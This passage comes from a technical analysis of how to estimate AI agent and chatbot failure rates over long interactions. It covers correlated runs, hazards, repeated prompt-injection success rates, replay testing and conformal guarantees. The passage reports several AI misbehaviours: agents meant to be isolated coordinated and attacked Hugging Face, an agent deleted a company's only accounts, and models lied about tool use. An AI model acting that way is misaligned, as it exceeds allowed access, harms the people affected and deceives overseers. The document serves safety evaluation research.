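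Memory links runs that happen at different times, as OpenAI's safety summaries link one user's conversations. An agent that keeps notes from Monday's task and reads them on Tuesday carries Monday's mistakes forward. Counting both runs as one episode is correct, but the unit soon becomes very large, and for an assistant that remembers everything it has done for one person, it covers the whole account.

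An agent can leave material behind even without a memory feature. In AISI's exercise, the agents ran on isolated machines but were linked by material that one of them had left on public websites. The tester's control over the agents' own files did not protect against this.

Simultaneous runs are linked when their agents communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. What one agent learned could change what the others did, so their runs were not independent samples.

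As with linked responses in a conversation, links between agents can remove almost all the evidence. If 1,200 independent runs produce no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.25%, but if the agents would all fail together or not at all, the ceiling is 95%.

IEC requires test runs to be independent "with respect to the cause of a failure", so runs may share things that have nothing to do with failing. Two agents that read the same manual can still count as separate draws if the manual doesn't cause either of them to fail. The wording also means that testers have to check independence after the runs. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated, and a tester who relied on the design of the experiment would have counted 1,200 units, but the logs showed that the agents were not isolated.

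When agents share an environment, the tester can count environments. If 1,200 agents work in 40 sealed groups of 30, and one unsafe action by any member fails the group, the test has 40 units. If no group fails, the ceiling on the failure rate is 7.2% per group. That is a high ceiling for a test of 1,200 agents, but the test covers failures that arise only when agents work together, which tests of single agents miss. The result applies to groups of 30, so a company that puts 300 agents on one project would need to test groups of 300. If its agents can reach the open internet, they may come across what other companies' agents have left there, and there may be no sealed group to count.

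## Whether per-step failure rates multiply over a long interaction

Steps are much easier to collect than complete runs, so testers would like to calculate how often a run fails from how often a single step fails. The usual method multiplies the steps' success rates. The resulting estimate of the run failure rate can be exactly right or too high by a factor of sixty, depending on how the failures are spread across runs.

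### One step rate, two episode rates

If every step fails with probability ε, whatever happens on the other steps, the chance of at least one failure in a run of t steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

If ε is 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps fails 63% of the time.

A tester who can't assume independence can still add the rates. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the *union bound*), so if each of t steps fails at rate ε, at most t × ε of runs contain a failed step. For 100 steps at 0.1%, the bound is 10%, close to the 9.5% for independent steps. For 1,000 steps it is 100%, which is uninformative. The bound also doesn't cover runs that go wrong without a single wrong step, such as the storage clean-up that deleted the only copy of a company's accounts.

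Now suppose that the agent fails on 10% of its steps in 1% of scenarios and never fails in the rest. The average failure rate per step is still 0.1%. Over 1,000 steps, nearly every run in the bad scenarios fails and no other run does, so about 1% of runs fail instead of 63%.

| Steps in the run | Union bound | Independent failures | Failures in 1% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
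| 10 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1.0% |

Each user in the bad scenarios has a 99.5% chance of at least one failure within 50 steps, much higher than the rate in the last column. The rate per run is low only because most failed steps occur in runs that have already failed.

When scenarios differ only in how often their steps fail, the formula for independent steps always overstates the failure rate per run. In other cases, it can understate that rate. Suppose an agent makes exactly one mistake in every ten-step task, at a random step. Its step failure rate is 10%, so the formula predicts a mistake in 65% of runs, but every run has one.

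### Multiplying hazards

Multiplication gives the exact answer if the tester uses the right probabilities. The *hazard* of a step is the probability that it fails given that no earlier step has failed. With h₁ as the hazard of the first step, h₂ of the second and so on, a run of t steps has no failure with probability

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ).

This holds no matter how the steps depend on one another. In the example with 1% bad scenarios, the hazard is 0.1% at the first step, 0.04% at the tenth and under 0.001% at the fiftieth. It falls because almost all the runs still clean at step 50 are in scenarios where the agent never fails, not because the agent has improved.

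Hazards also differ from average per-step failure rates when one failure causes others. If every first failure leads to nine more and 0.1% of the steps in a log are failures, a first failure happens only about once in 10,000 steps. A run of 1,000 steps then has about a 9.5% chance of at least one failure, instead of the 63% you would get by treating the logged failures as independent.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show that accurate confidence reports for each step aren't enough to calculate how often a whole task succeeds. An agent's reports are *calibrated* if they match the facts, so that 90% of the steps given 90% confidence succeed. Suppose both steps of a two-step task succeed if a single coin toss lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always reports 50% is calibrated.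 Multiplying gives 25% for the task, but the true rate is 50%. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the reports are still calibrated, but the task never succeeds.

For any two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact answer is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 in the first coin example and −1 in the second. If both steps succeed 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is 1.99% when ρ is 0, about 1.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 1% when ρ is 1. With three or more steps, the correlations between pairs no longer settle the answer, and the tester needs the hazards.

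Part of the problem comes from how the judge labels the steps. In the second coin example, the first step meets its own goal but makes the second certain to fail. A judge could instead count a step as successful only if the task is still achievable afterwards. Lin and colleagues conclude that this labelling removes the mismatch, although nobody can observe the label while the agent is working. It does so in the second example but not in the first, where both steps still succeed on heads and the product is still 25% when the true rate is 50%.

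### Measured links between steps

Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly steps depend on one another in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks. They ran two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B for 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B for 416, with a limit of 50 steps per run. A planner that can solve each task labeled the steps by calculating how far the agent was from the goal.

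The table shows the correlation between a step succeeding and all earlier steps having succeeded. It compares repeated runs of the same game, so differences in difficulty between games don't affect the correlation.

| What counts as a successful step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't move further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| The game allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
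| The agent moves closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All six correlations are positive, although Llama's 0.021 is too small to distinguish from zero. Qwen's correlation is eleven times stronger under the strictest label than under the loosest, so a tester who reports how strongly steps depend on one another also has to say which label they used. Pooling all the games under the loosest label raised Qwen's correlation from 0.035 to 0.079, probably because some games are harder than others.

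Even weak links add up. Under the loosest label, multiplying Qwen's average step success rates predicts that 49% of runs have no wrong step in the first 20, and the true figure was 62%. At 50 steps the prediction is 14% and the true figure 27%. The reason is that the gap between a step's average success rate p and its success rate after a clean record equals

ρ √(p(1 − p)) √((1 − R)/R),

where ρ is now the correlation in the table and R is the share of runs still clean. The last factor grows as R shrinks. With p at 96% and ρ at 0.08, a step after a clean record fails 3.5% of the time when 90% of runs are still clean and 2.4% when half are, compared with 4% for steps in general.

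In a companion test, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. The correlation was close to zero in three of the four conditions and 0.09 in the fourth, where maths problems shared one context. This suggests that steps affect one another mainly when later steps build on earlier results.

The chains also showed that multiplying an agent's own confidence in each step poorly predicts its success over the whole chain. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.16 to 0.20 for a single question and 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain. Overconfidence on each question caused about ten times as much of the error as the correlation did. Small errors in confidence also grow over long runs. An agent that claims 99.5% success per step but achieves 99% would predict a 61% chance of completing 100 steps without a failure, when the true chance is 37%.

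In ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence in its individual steps was too low throughout the run. Its forecast of finishing the task was on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps, but 42 points too high over the last ten. Anyone using such forecasts to decide when to stop an agent would get the most misleading ones just before it ran out of steps.

### Retries and recovery

Multiplying per-step success rates assumes that one failed step makes the whole run fail. That is wrong for agents that can repeat a failed tool call or change their plan. Suppose each step fails 5% of the time and a run has 20 steps. If any failure is final, about 36% of runs succeed. If the agent notices each failure and can retry once, and the retry independently has the same 5% chance of failing, a step fails only 0.25% of the time and about 95% of runs succeed.

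Recovery was less successful in ALFWorld. Qwen made at least one wrong step in 201 of its 512 runs. In 60% of those 201 runs it later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but it completed the task in only 10% of them, apparently because it had used up too many of its 50 steps. Since 263 runs succeeded in total, about 68 must have failed without a wrong step. The loosest label allows this because an agent that stays where it is never moves away from the goal.

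Those 68 runs are 27% of the 249 failed runs, which suggests that the 50-step figure above covers only runs that reached the limit. Most successful runs had stopped by then, so the figures for different numbers of steps cover different groups of runs.

Safety guarantees usually count a conversation as failed after one bad response, so the model can't recover by behaving well afterwards. Some harms are also irreversible in practice. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with emailing the wrong person, which it can't. Multiplying per-step failure rates therefore suits irreversible harm better than task completion, although most published measurements are of task completion.

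### A worst-case rate for every turn

A tester can also validly multiply per-turn probabilities if they start from a limit that holds at every turn, whatever came before. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) defines p as the lowest probability, over all safe conversation states and all permitted attacks, that the next turn is also safe. Every hazard is then at most 1 − p, and a conversation of k turns stays safe with probability at least pᵏ. The turns don't need to be independent, because p already covers the worst history.

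The drawback is that the bound soon becomes useless as conversations get longer. At p = 0.95, it guarantees that at least about 60% of conversations stay safe for ten turns, 36% for 20 turns and 8% for 50. An operator who wanted to guarantee that 90% of conversations stay safe could allow only two turns.

Liu and colleagues get a tighter bound by grouping similar states of a conversation into *modes*. Suppose a turn that stays within a mode is safe with probability at least 0.98, and a turn that moves to another mode is safe with probability at least 0.7. A conversation of 20 turns with three moves is then safe with probability at least 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or 24%. They compare this with a bound that assumes a worst case of 0.9 for every turn, which gives 12%. The 0.7 seems inconsistent with that worst case, since a move between modes is also a turn. If moves were also safe with probability at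 least 0.9, the mode bound would be 52%, so grouping states may improve the bound more than the example suggests.

They also prove that p alone can't support a better guarantee than pᵏ. Their proof describes a system that forgets everything between turns and is safe with probability p on each one, so its probability of staying safe for k turns is exactly pᵏ. Real chatbots may not behave this way, but a better guarantee needs evidence about how a system's turns depend on one another, such as the modes.

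Their other improvement, *safety persistence*, doesn't work. It uses each conversation's safety margin, which is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system is persistent if, from any safe state and under any permitted attack, the next state has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping a fixed share of the previous margin. By the theorem, k turns stay safe with probability at least βᵏ, which is higher than pᵏ whenever β is greater than p.

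But β can't be greater than p. The persistence event requires the next state to be safe and adds a condition about the margin, so it can't be more likely than safety alone. This holds for every state and attack, including the worst ones. The bound βᵏ is valid but never better than pᵏ.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report a β of 0.79 and a p of 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an older open model. This could happen because they estimate β from the share of 100 sampled cases per mode in which the condition held, with an allowance for sampling error, while p is supposed to be a worst case. An average over typical cases can easily exceed the minimum over all cases.

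The same problem affects the bound that combines modes and persistence. The βs in its formula cancel, except for one factor of β for each move between modes, so the combined bound can't exceed the bound from modes alone. The paper reports the opposite for LLaMA-2 over five turns, with 36% for the combined bound and 34% for modes alone. The plain pᵏ gives 29%.

The guarantee covers only attacks that change up to five characters of a reference message, for example by writing "lok" for "lock". It does not cover a person who works towards a harmful question over several innocent-looking messages. Liu and colleagues did simulate such an attack from fixed templates, and 55% of the five-turn conversations with LLaMA-2 stayed safe. That is above the certified figure, but it comes from one scripted attacker. The team also estimated the safety of each mode from 100 altered prompts, so the certified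 figures use sampled averages where the theorem requires worst cases.

Their simulations are better evidence about whether failure rates multiply. Under the character-level attack, 66% of LLaMA-2's conversations stayed safe for five turns. If each later block of five turns had been equally risky, 19% would have stayed safe for 20 turns. The measured figure was 30%, so the failure rate among conversations that were still safe seems to have fallen as they went on.

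### What repeated attacks show

Developers now publish how often an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, which allows a direct test of whether attempts are independent. Most of these figures are for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of very strong attacks on that model in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the same rates after 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with each model. These results are for an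 agent working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Claude model | First attempt | Within several attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

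The measured rate is lower than the prediction in every row. Rounding can't quite explain the gap even for Opus 5, because a published 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which would still predict 2.2%. That gap is small enough to be sampling error, but the gaps for the older models over 100 or 200 attempts are much too large. Attackers needed 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 to reach a success rate they would have reached after eight if the attempts were independent.

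For Opus 4.5, the hazard fell from 4.7% on the first attempt to an average of about 3.9% on the next nine and 0.65% on the last 90. A simple mixture of scenarios reproduces this. If each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never succeeds in the other 37%, the success rates are 4.7% on the first attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within 100. The hazard could also fall because attackers try their best ideas first, or because their later attempts resemble earlier ones. The published totals can't distinguish these explanations, but the results for each scenario could.

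The slow rise protects a single target more than it hinders the attacker. Someone who tries 100 times against one agent succeeds at least once 63% of the time, but someone who attacks 100 unrelated agents once each has 100 nearly independent chances of 4.7%, which give about a 99% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues use the same kind of calculation for separate queries across a deployment. Dividing the 63% evenly over 100 attempts is also misleading, because it gives 0.63% per attempt, less than a seventh of the true rate for a first attempt.

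Some published attack success rates measure the share of all attacks that succeed. Anthropic reports a 1.4% rate of this kind for Opus 4.5 in a web browser with its improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, so if the successes were in different environments, far more than 1.4% of environments could have been breached at least once. The 1.4% can't be compared with the 63%, which comes from a different test and measures success within 100 attempts.

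### Whether the hazard is constant

The hazard falls over repeated attacks on one scenario, but it may not fall for an agent working through a long task. If it stays constant at 1% per step, half of all runs have had no failure after 69 steps, and a quarter have had none after 138. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord described agents as having half-lives in this sense. One number would then cover runs of every length, as a constant failure rate per hour does.

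Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task with up to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. The tasks included keeping account balances and following a hidden chain of links with a tool. A curve with a constant success rate per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, which supports Ord's reading, but only against those two alternatives.

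Mittal also reports that the hazard rises during a run, citing a fall in average accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. However, that average includes steps taken after an earlier mistake, which the hazard excludes by definition. Suppose the hazard is a constant 5%, a run has 30 steps, and every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Average accuracy then falls from 76% over the first ten steps to 27% over the last ten, much more than in Mittal's data, although the hazard never changes.

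The hidden-chain task, which a model passes or fails as a whole, gives better evidence of a rising hazard. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time over two and four steps, 87% of the time over eight, and 13% over 16. If the hazard were constant, 87% over eight steps would imply 76% over 16. The published rates all appear to be multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, but the gap between 76% and 13% is unlikely to be chance. Longer chains may still have been harder from the first step. The hazard would then differ between tasks without rising within any of them. The same objection applies to Khanal and colleagues' finding that success fell faster than would be expected if steps were independent.

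Mittal's projections for longer tasks show how averaging unlike cases can mislead. The average success rate per step was 0.61, which would give about 2% success over eight steps if multiplied, yet Mittal projects 42% over eight steps and 24% over 100. This is probably because the projections average separate curves for each model and task. Combinations with almost perfect steps keep the average high at any length, while the others drop to zero. The failure rate per step therefore falls along the averaged curve even if it is constant in each separate curve.

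*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) seems to support a third view, that most of the danger comes early. A language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and marked the earliest fault that led to each failure. The paper gives the fault's position for 88 of these runs, and the median was 18% of the way through. But a constant hazard would also put the median first fault there if it were high enough that only about one run in 40 had no fault. The study left out successful runs, so it can't show whether the hazard was constant or falling.

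Wang and colleagues' sample leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a mistake, corrected it and finished the job, so the study shows how unrepaired mistakes survive but not how often agents repair them. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end. The agents acted on it in only seven of those 68 runs, and no response fully removed the error.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used both successes and failures from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. All three attempts failed in 65.0% of model-task pairs, all three succeeded in 12.5%, and results were mixed in 22.5%. The overall success rate was about 24%. If every model had that chance of success on every task, 45% of pairs would be all failures, 1% all successes and 54% mixed. Most of the variation therefore lies between model-task pairs,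 as in the example with 1% bad scenarios.

In the mixed cases, Lee compared each model's successful and failed runs at the same task. Lee counted a tool as usual for a task if more than half of the successful runs had used it. Lee found that one call to an unusual tool raised the chance that the next was also unusual by 22.7 percentage points, which is direct evidence that unusual calls cluster within a run. Successful and failed runs stayed equally close to the usual tools for the first half and differed clearly only by three-quarters of the way through.

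Lee infers that runs drift into failure gradually, which appears to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding of early faults. Both could be right, because they measured different things. Most of the early faults were wrong decisions and invented facts. An agent that misreads a price at step three can keep using the usual tools until the consequences force it to try something else.

An experiment could settle whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. The tester would choose a set of scenarios, decide in advance what counts as a failed step, and run the same agent many times on each scenario. The data would include every run, even successful and interrupted ones, and record where the first failure occurred, if there was one. For each scenario, the tester would then plot the share of runs without a failure, on a logarithmic scale, against the number of steps. A straight line means a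 constant hazard, a line that steepens means a rising one, and a line that flattens means a falling one. Each scenario needs its own plot because combining scenarios with different constant hazards also produces a line that flattens.

An experiment that measures how the per-step failure rate changes over an interaction needs many runs, because only runs that have not yet failed provide information about the rate at later steps. If the rate is 1% per step, about 134 of 1,000 runs are left after 200 steps. When harmful actions are rare, nearly every run stays clean, and there are too few first failures to reveal a trend. At a rate of one in 100,000 per step, 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each would produce about ten first failures.

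## What happens when the model's outputs shape its later inputs

Before releasing a new chatbot, a developer can test it on the logs of the old one. Real users wrote the messages in those logs, but they wrote many of them in response to the old model's replies. The new model would have replied differently, and users would then have sent it different messages. A failure rate measured on one model's logs therefore may not hold for another model, even if the users are the same people with the same aims.

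### The model is part of the reference distribution

Let M be the model and E its environment, which includes users, tools and websites. E(o₁) is the probability that an episode opens with the observation o₁, such as a user's first message. M(a₁ | o₁) is the probability that the model responds to o₁ with the reply or action a₁. After two replies and the user's third message, the history so far has probability

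E(o₁) × M(a₁ | o₁) × E(o₂ | o₁, a₁) × M(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) × E(o₃ | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂).

This is also the probability of the third request, since a request includes everything that came before it. M appears twice in this formula and would appear 99 times in the formula for the hundredth request. Only the first request has a distribution that doesn't depend on the model.

Testers who run a new model from the start of every episode replace M everywhere and get the right distribution. Replaying logs uses the new model only for the next response, after a history that the old model helped produce. Replay gives the right answer if the new model would have made the same choices, or if its different choices don't lead to contexts with different failure rates.

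Suppose every conversation lasts 20 turns and its context is either ordinary or drifted. A response fails 0.1% of the time in an ordinary context and 10% of the time in a drifted one, such as a role-play that has made the model less cautious. Every conversation starts out ordinary, and one that drifts stays drifted. In an ordinary context, each reply has a 0.1% chance of causing drift with the old model and a 1% chance with the new one. The two models are otherwise identical.

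| Turn | Drifted contexts, old model | Drifted contexts, new model | New model's failure rate predicted by replay | New model's true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 0.14% | 0.49% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 0.19% | 0.96% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 17.4% | 0.29% | 1.82% |
| Average of all 20 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 0.19% | 0.99% |

Replay underestimates the new model's failure rate by a factor of five. The predicted 0.19% is also the old model's rate, so the tester would conclude that the two models are equally safe.

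Testers could detect the difference by replay if the judge also recorded which responses cause drift. They would then measure a rate of 1% for the new model and 0.1% for the old one, and could calculate the true failure rate. But a reply that causes drift may be harmless, such as agreeing to play a character, and a judge looking for failures would pass it. The testers would have to know in advance which harmless replies lead to failures later.

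### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings of the expert's choices. When the program makes a mistake, the mistake affects what it sees next. It may then face situations that the expert never got into, so the recordings don't show how to get out of them. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces this problem back to an observation from 1989 and describes how it keeps recurring in self-driving.

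Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how quickly the mistakes can add up. Suppose the learner chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. If it stayed in such situations for T steps, it would make T × ε mistakes on average. But after its first mistake it may get every remaining step wrong, so a first mistake at step 1 can cost T mistakes, one at step 2 can cost T − 1, and so on. If the risk of a first mistake is about ε at every step, the expected total can reach

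ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2.

The total can be higher still if the errors are concentrated in the early steps, up to the published limit of T²ε. With ε at 0.1% and T at 100 steps, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average if errors didn't compound, about 5 if they compounded and the risk were spread evenly across the steps, and at most 10.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) includes an example that resembles text generation. A learner predicts the next item in a sequence. During training it is always given the correct previous item, but in use it is given its own previous output. If its error rate in training is 0.1%, the paper's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 items and 284 over 1,000. One such task is repeating the previous symbol, either 0 or 1, where a mistake makes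 every later symbol wrong until another mistake corrects it.

Ross and colleagues address this by training the learner on the situations it gets itself into. Their method, DAgger, first trains the learner on recordings of the expert. The learner then acts, and the expert says what to do in each situation it reaches. These answers are added to the training data, and the learner is trained again. After several rounds, the data cover the learner's own situations as well as the expert's. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier approaches.

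With ε now measured in the learner's own situations, the extra cost is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can quickly correct the mistake, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the mistake is irreversible, like deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

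By 2024, theorists had shown that quadratic growth can be avoided even without this extra training. The T²ε limit uses only the average error per step. Suppose instead that the probability of any event over a complete run differs by at most η between the learner and the expert. If the total cost of a run always lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected cost is then at most η × R above the expert's, however long the run. Ordinary training on the recorded actions can make η small, given enough recordings of complete runs. The number of recordings needed doesn't have to grow with their length, as long as the learner is capable of matching the expert and uses the same parameters at every step. A low error rate on single steps doesn't establish that η is small.

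### Why old logs are hard to correct

A tester might try to correct the logs by giving more weight to runs that the new model is more likely to produce. This is *importance sampling*. The weight of a run is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's factors appear in both probabilities and cancel, which leaves

[N(a₁ | h₁) ÷ M(a₁ | h₁)] × [N(a₂ | h₂) ÷ M(a₂ | h₂)] × …,

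where N is the new model and h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories before each action. The tester doesn't need to know anything about how users behave. In the drift example, a reply that causes drift gets a weight of 10, and the weighted average comes out at the correct 0.99%.

Reweighting the old model's logs to evaluate a new model becomes unreliable as runs get longer. Suppose each step offers two actions. The old model picks them equally often, and the new one picks the first 80% of the time, so the weights are 1.6 for the first action and 0.4 for the second. These average 1 over the old model's choices, so the estimate is right on average. But the average squared weight is 1.36 for one step and 1.36^n for a run of n steps. Dividing the number of logged runs by 1.36^n gives roughly the number of fresh runs of the new model they are equivalent to. A million logged runs are equivalent to about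 46,000 fresh ones at 10 steps, about 2,100 at 20 steps, and less than one at 50 steps.

In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), Liu, Tang and colleagues call this exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon". *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of runs needed can double with every added step. One standard improvement weights each step only by the choices made up to that point. But in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found that this isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance when runs have a fixed length.

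The 2018 paper proposes weighting the situations a model visits instead of the whole path it took to reach them. In its example, the old program usually moves clockwise around a circle of positions and the new one usually moves anticlockwise. Their paths differ so much that path weights soon become unusable. Yet over time both programs visit every position equally often, so a single ratio per step is enough. This works because the programs keep returning to the same positions. Conversations rarely return to exactly the same state because each new message lengthens the history. A tester would therefore first have to decide which histories count as equivalent.

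Language models add other obstacles. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, notes that a model can write almost anything at each step, so the old model may have had almost no chance of producing what the new one would write. The logs then contain no examples of such runs, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. The logging model may also be unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) deals with logs that may mix several models, prompts and agent versions, for which nobody can calculate the old probabilities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) avoids multiplying weights across turns by evaluating each turn separately, so it makes no claim about the long-run effects of a coaching policy.

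For single responses, it is easier to run the new model on the logged request than to guess from the old model's response. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating text is cheap compared with having experts grade it. Running the new model for a whole conversation also requires a simulated user.

### Exchangeability and conformal guarantees

*Conformal prediction* is a popular way to guarantee something about a model without knowing much about the model or its data. Suppose a tester gives each of 99 past responses a risk score and sets an alarm that goes off above the highest score. If the next response is exchangeable with those 99, it has at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm.

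Feedback breaks this exchangeability. Suppose the 99 scores come from first turns in the drift example, and responses in drifted contexts always score higher than those in ordinary ones. By the new model's twentieth turn, 17.4% of contexts have drifted, so the response's score has about an 18% chance of exceeding the threshold, instead of 1%.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a weighted version of the method for feedback covariate shift, where past data determine the distribution of the next input. The weights depend on the rule that turns past data into the next input. In a conversation, that rule includes how the user picks the next message, which nobody can write down. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) divides methods that avoid such weights into those that model how data depend on one another over time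 and those that adjust the threshold after each miss. Modelling the dependence requires assumptions about how the data arise. Adjusting the threshold requires finding out promptly whether each output was a miss, and it typically controls the long-run share of misses, which does not rule out a catastrophic first miss.

Other agents' outputs can break the guarantee too. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates a model while it answers questions alone, then lets it read other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, the model often abandoned its own correct one, although the question hadn't changed. An existing safeguard is meant to pass doubtful answers to a human. On questions where the model had switched, the safeguard accepted the attacker's answer 12% of the time with a pooled predictor and 71% of the time with the largest single model tested.

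Sampling whole conversations restores exchangeability, unless the developer keeps retraining the model on the data it collects. In the setting of *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026), each round's data determine the next version of the system, which in turn determines the next round's data, so standard conformal guarantees don't directly apply.

### Which bounds survive

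A bound that holds for every history, such as the one domain certification gives for each particular unwanted response, still holds when the model's own outputs shape that history. If such a bound limits the chance of failure to ε at each turn, then by the union bound the chance that a T-turn run contains a failure is still at most T × ε.

An average-case bound supports the same sum only if the average is over conversation histories that the tested model itself produced. In the drift example, 12.2% of the new model's conversations contain at least one failure. Multiplying its true per-turn failure rate of 0.99% by 20 turns gives 19.7%, which is a valid ceiling. The 0.19% rate measured on replayed conversations gives 3.9%, less than a third of the actual 12.2%.

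Imitation learning's bound on the chance of making any mistake does not carry over directly to harmful responses. The learner's number of mistakes can grow with T², but the chance of making at least one is still at most T × ε if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, because the learner stays in the expert's situations until its first mistake. In that bound, ε counts every departure from the expert, while a safety judge counts only harmful responses. Two language models word almost every reply differently, usually harmlessly, and any of those differences could lead the conversation to a new situation.

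A bound that holds for every history has to cover the worst context. In the drift example, that means 10% per turn, which adds up to a useless 200% over 20 turns. The tester may get a tighter bound by showing that the new model makes no kind of context more than C times as common as it was in the logs. The new model's failure rate is then at most C times the replayed rate. In the example, drifted contexts are about 9.5 times as common with the new model, so the bound is 1.8%, above the true rate of 0.99%. But finding C requires information about the new model's own conversations, and with enough of those the tester could measure the failure rate directly.

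### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

How much this matters depends on how strongly real contexts change when the model changes. The largest published test is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI team takes a real conversation with an existing model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the candidate model write the next reply. Another model judges whether that reply shows any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The team uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the candidate is released, the team judges its real conversations in the same way and compares the rates.

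In this method, called replay, the old model wrote the earlier replies and the new model writes only the last one. Replay has a large advantage over invented tests, which models often recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost all traditional test cases as tests.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were released between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved its software and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release. Williams and colleagues state that nobody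 on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two mistakes in their comparison figures, and both corrections made their method look worse.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. For comparison, the team used "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

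The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
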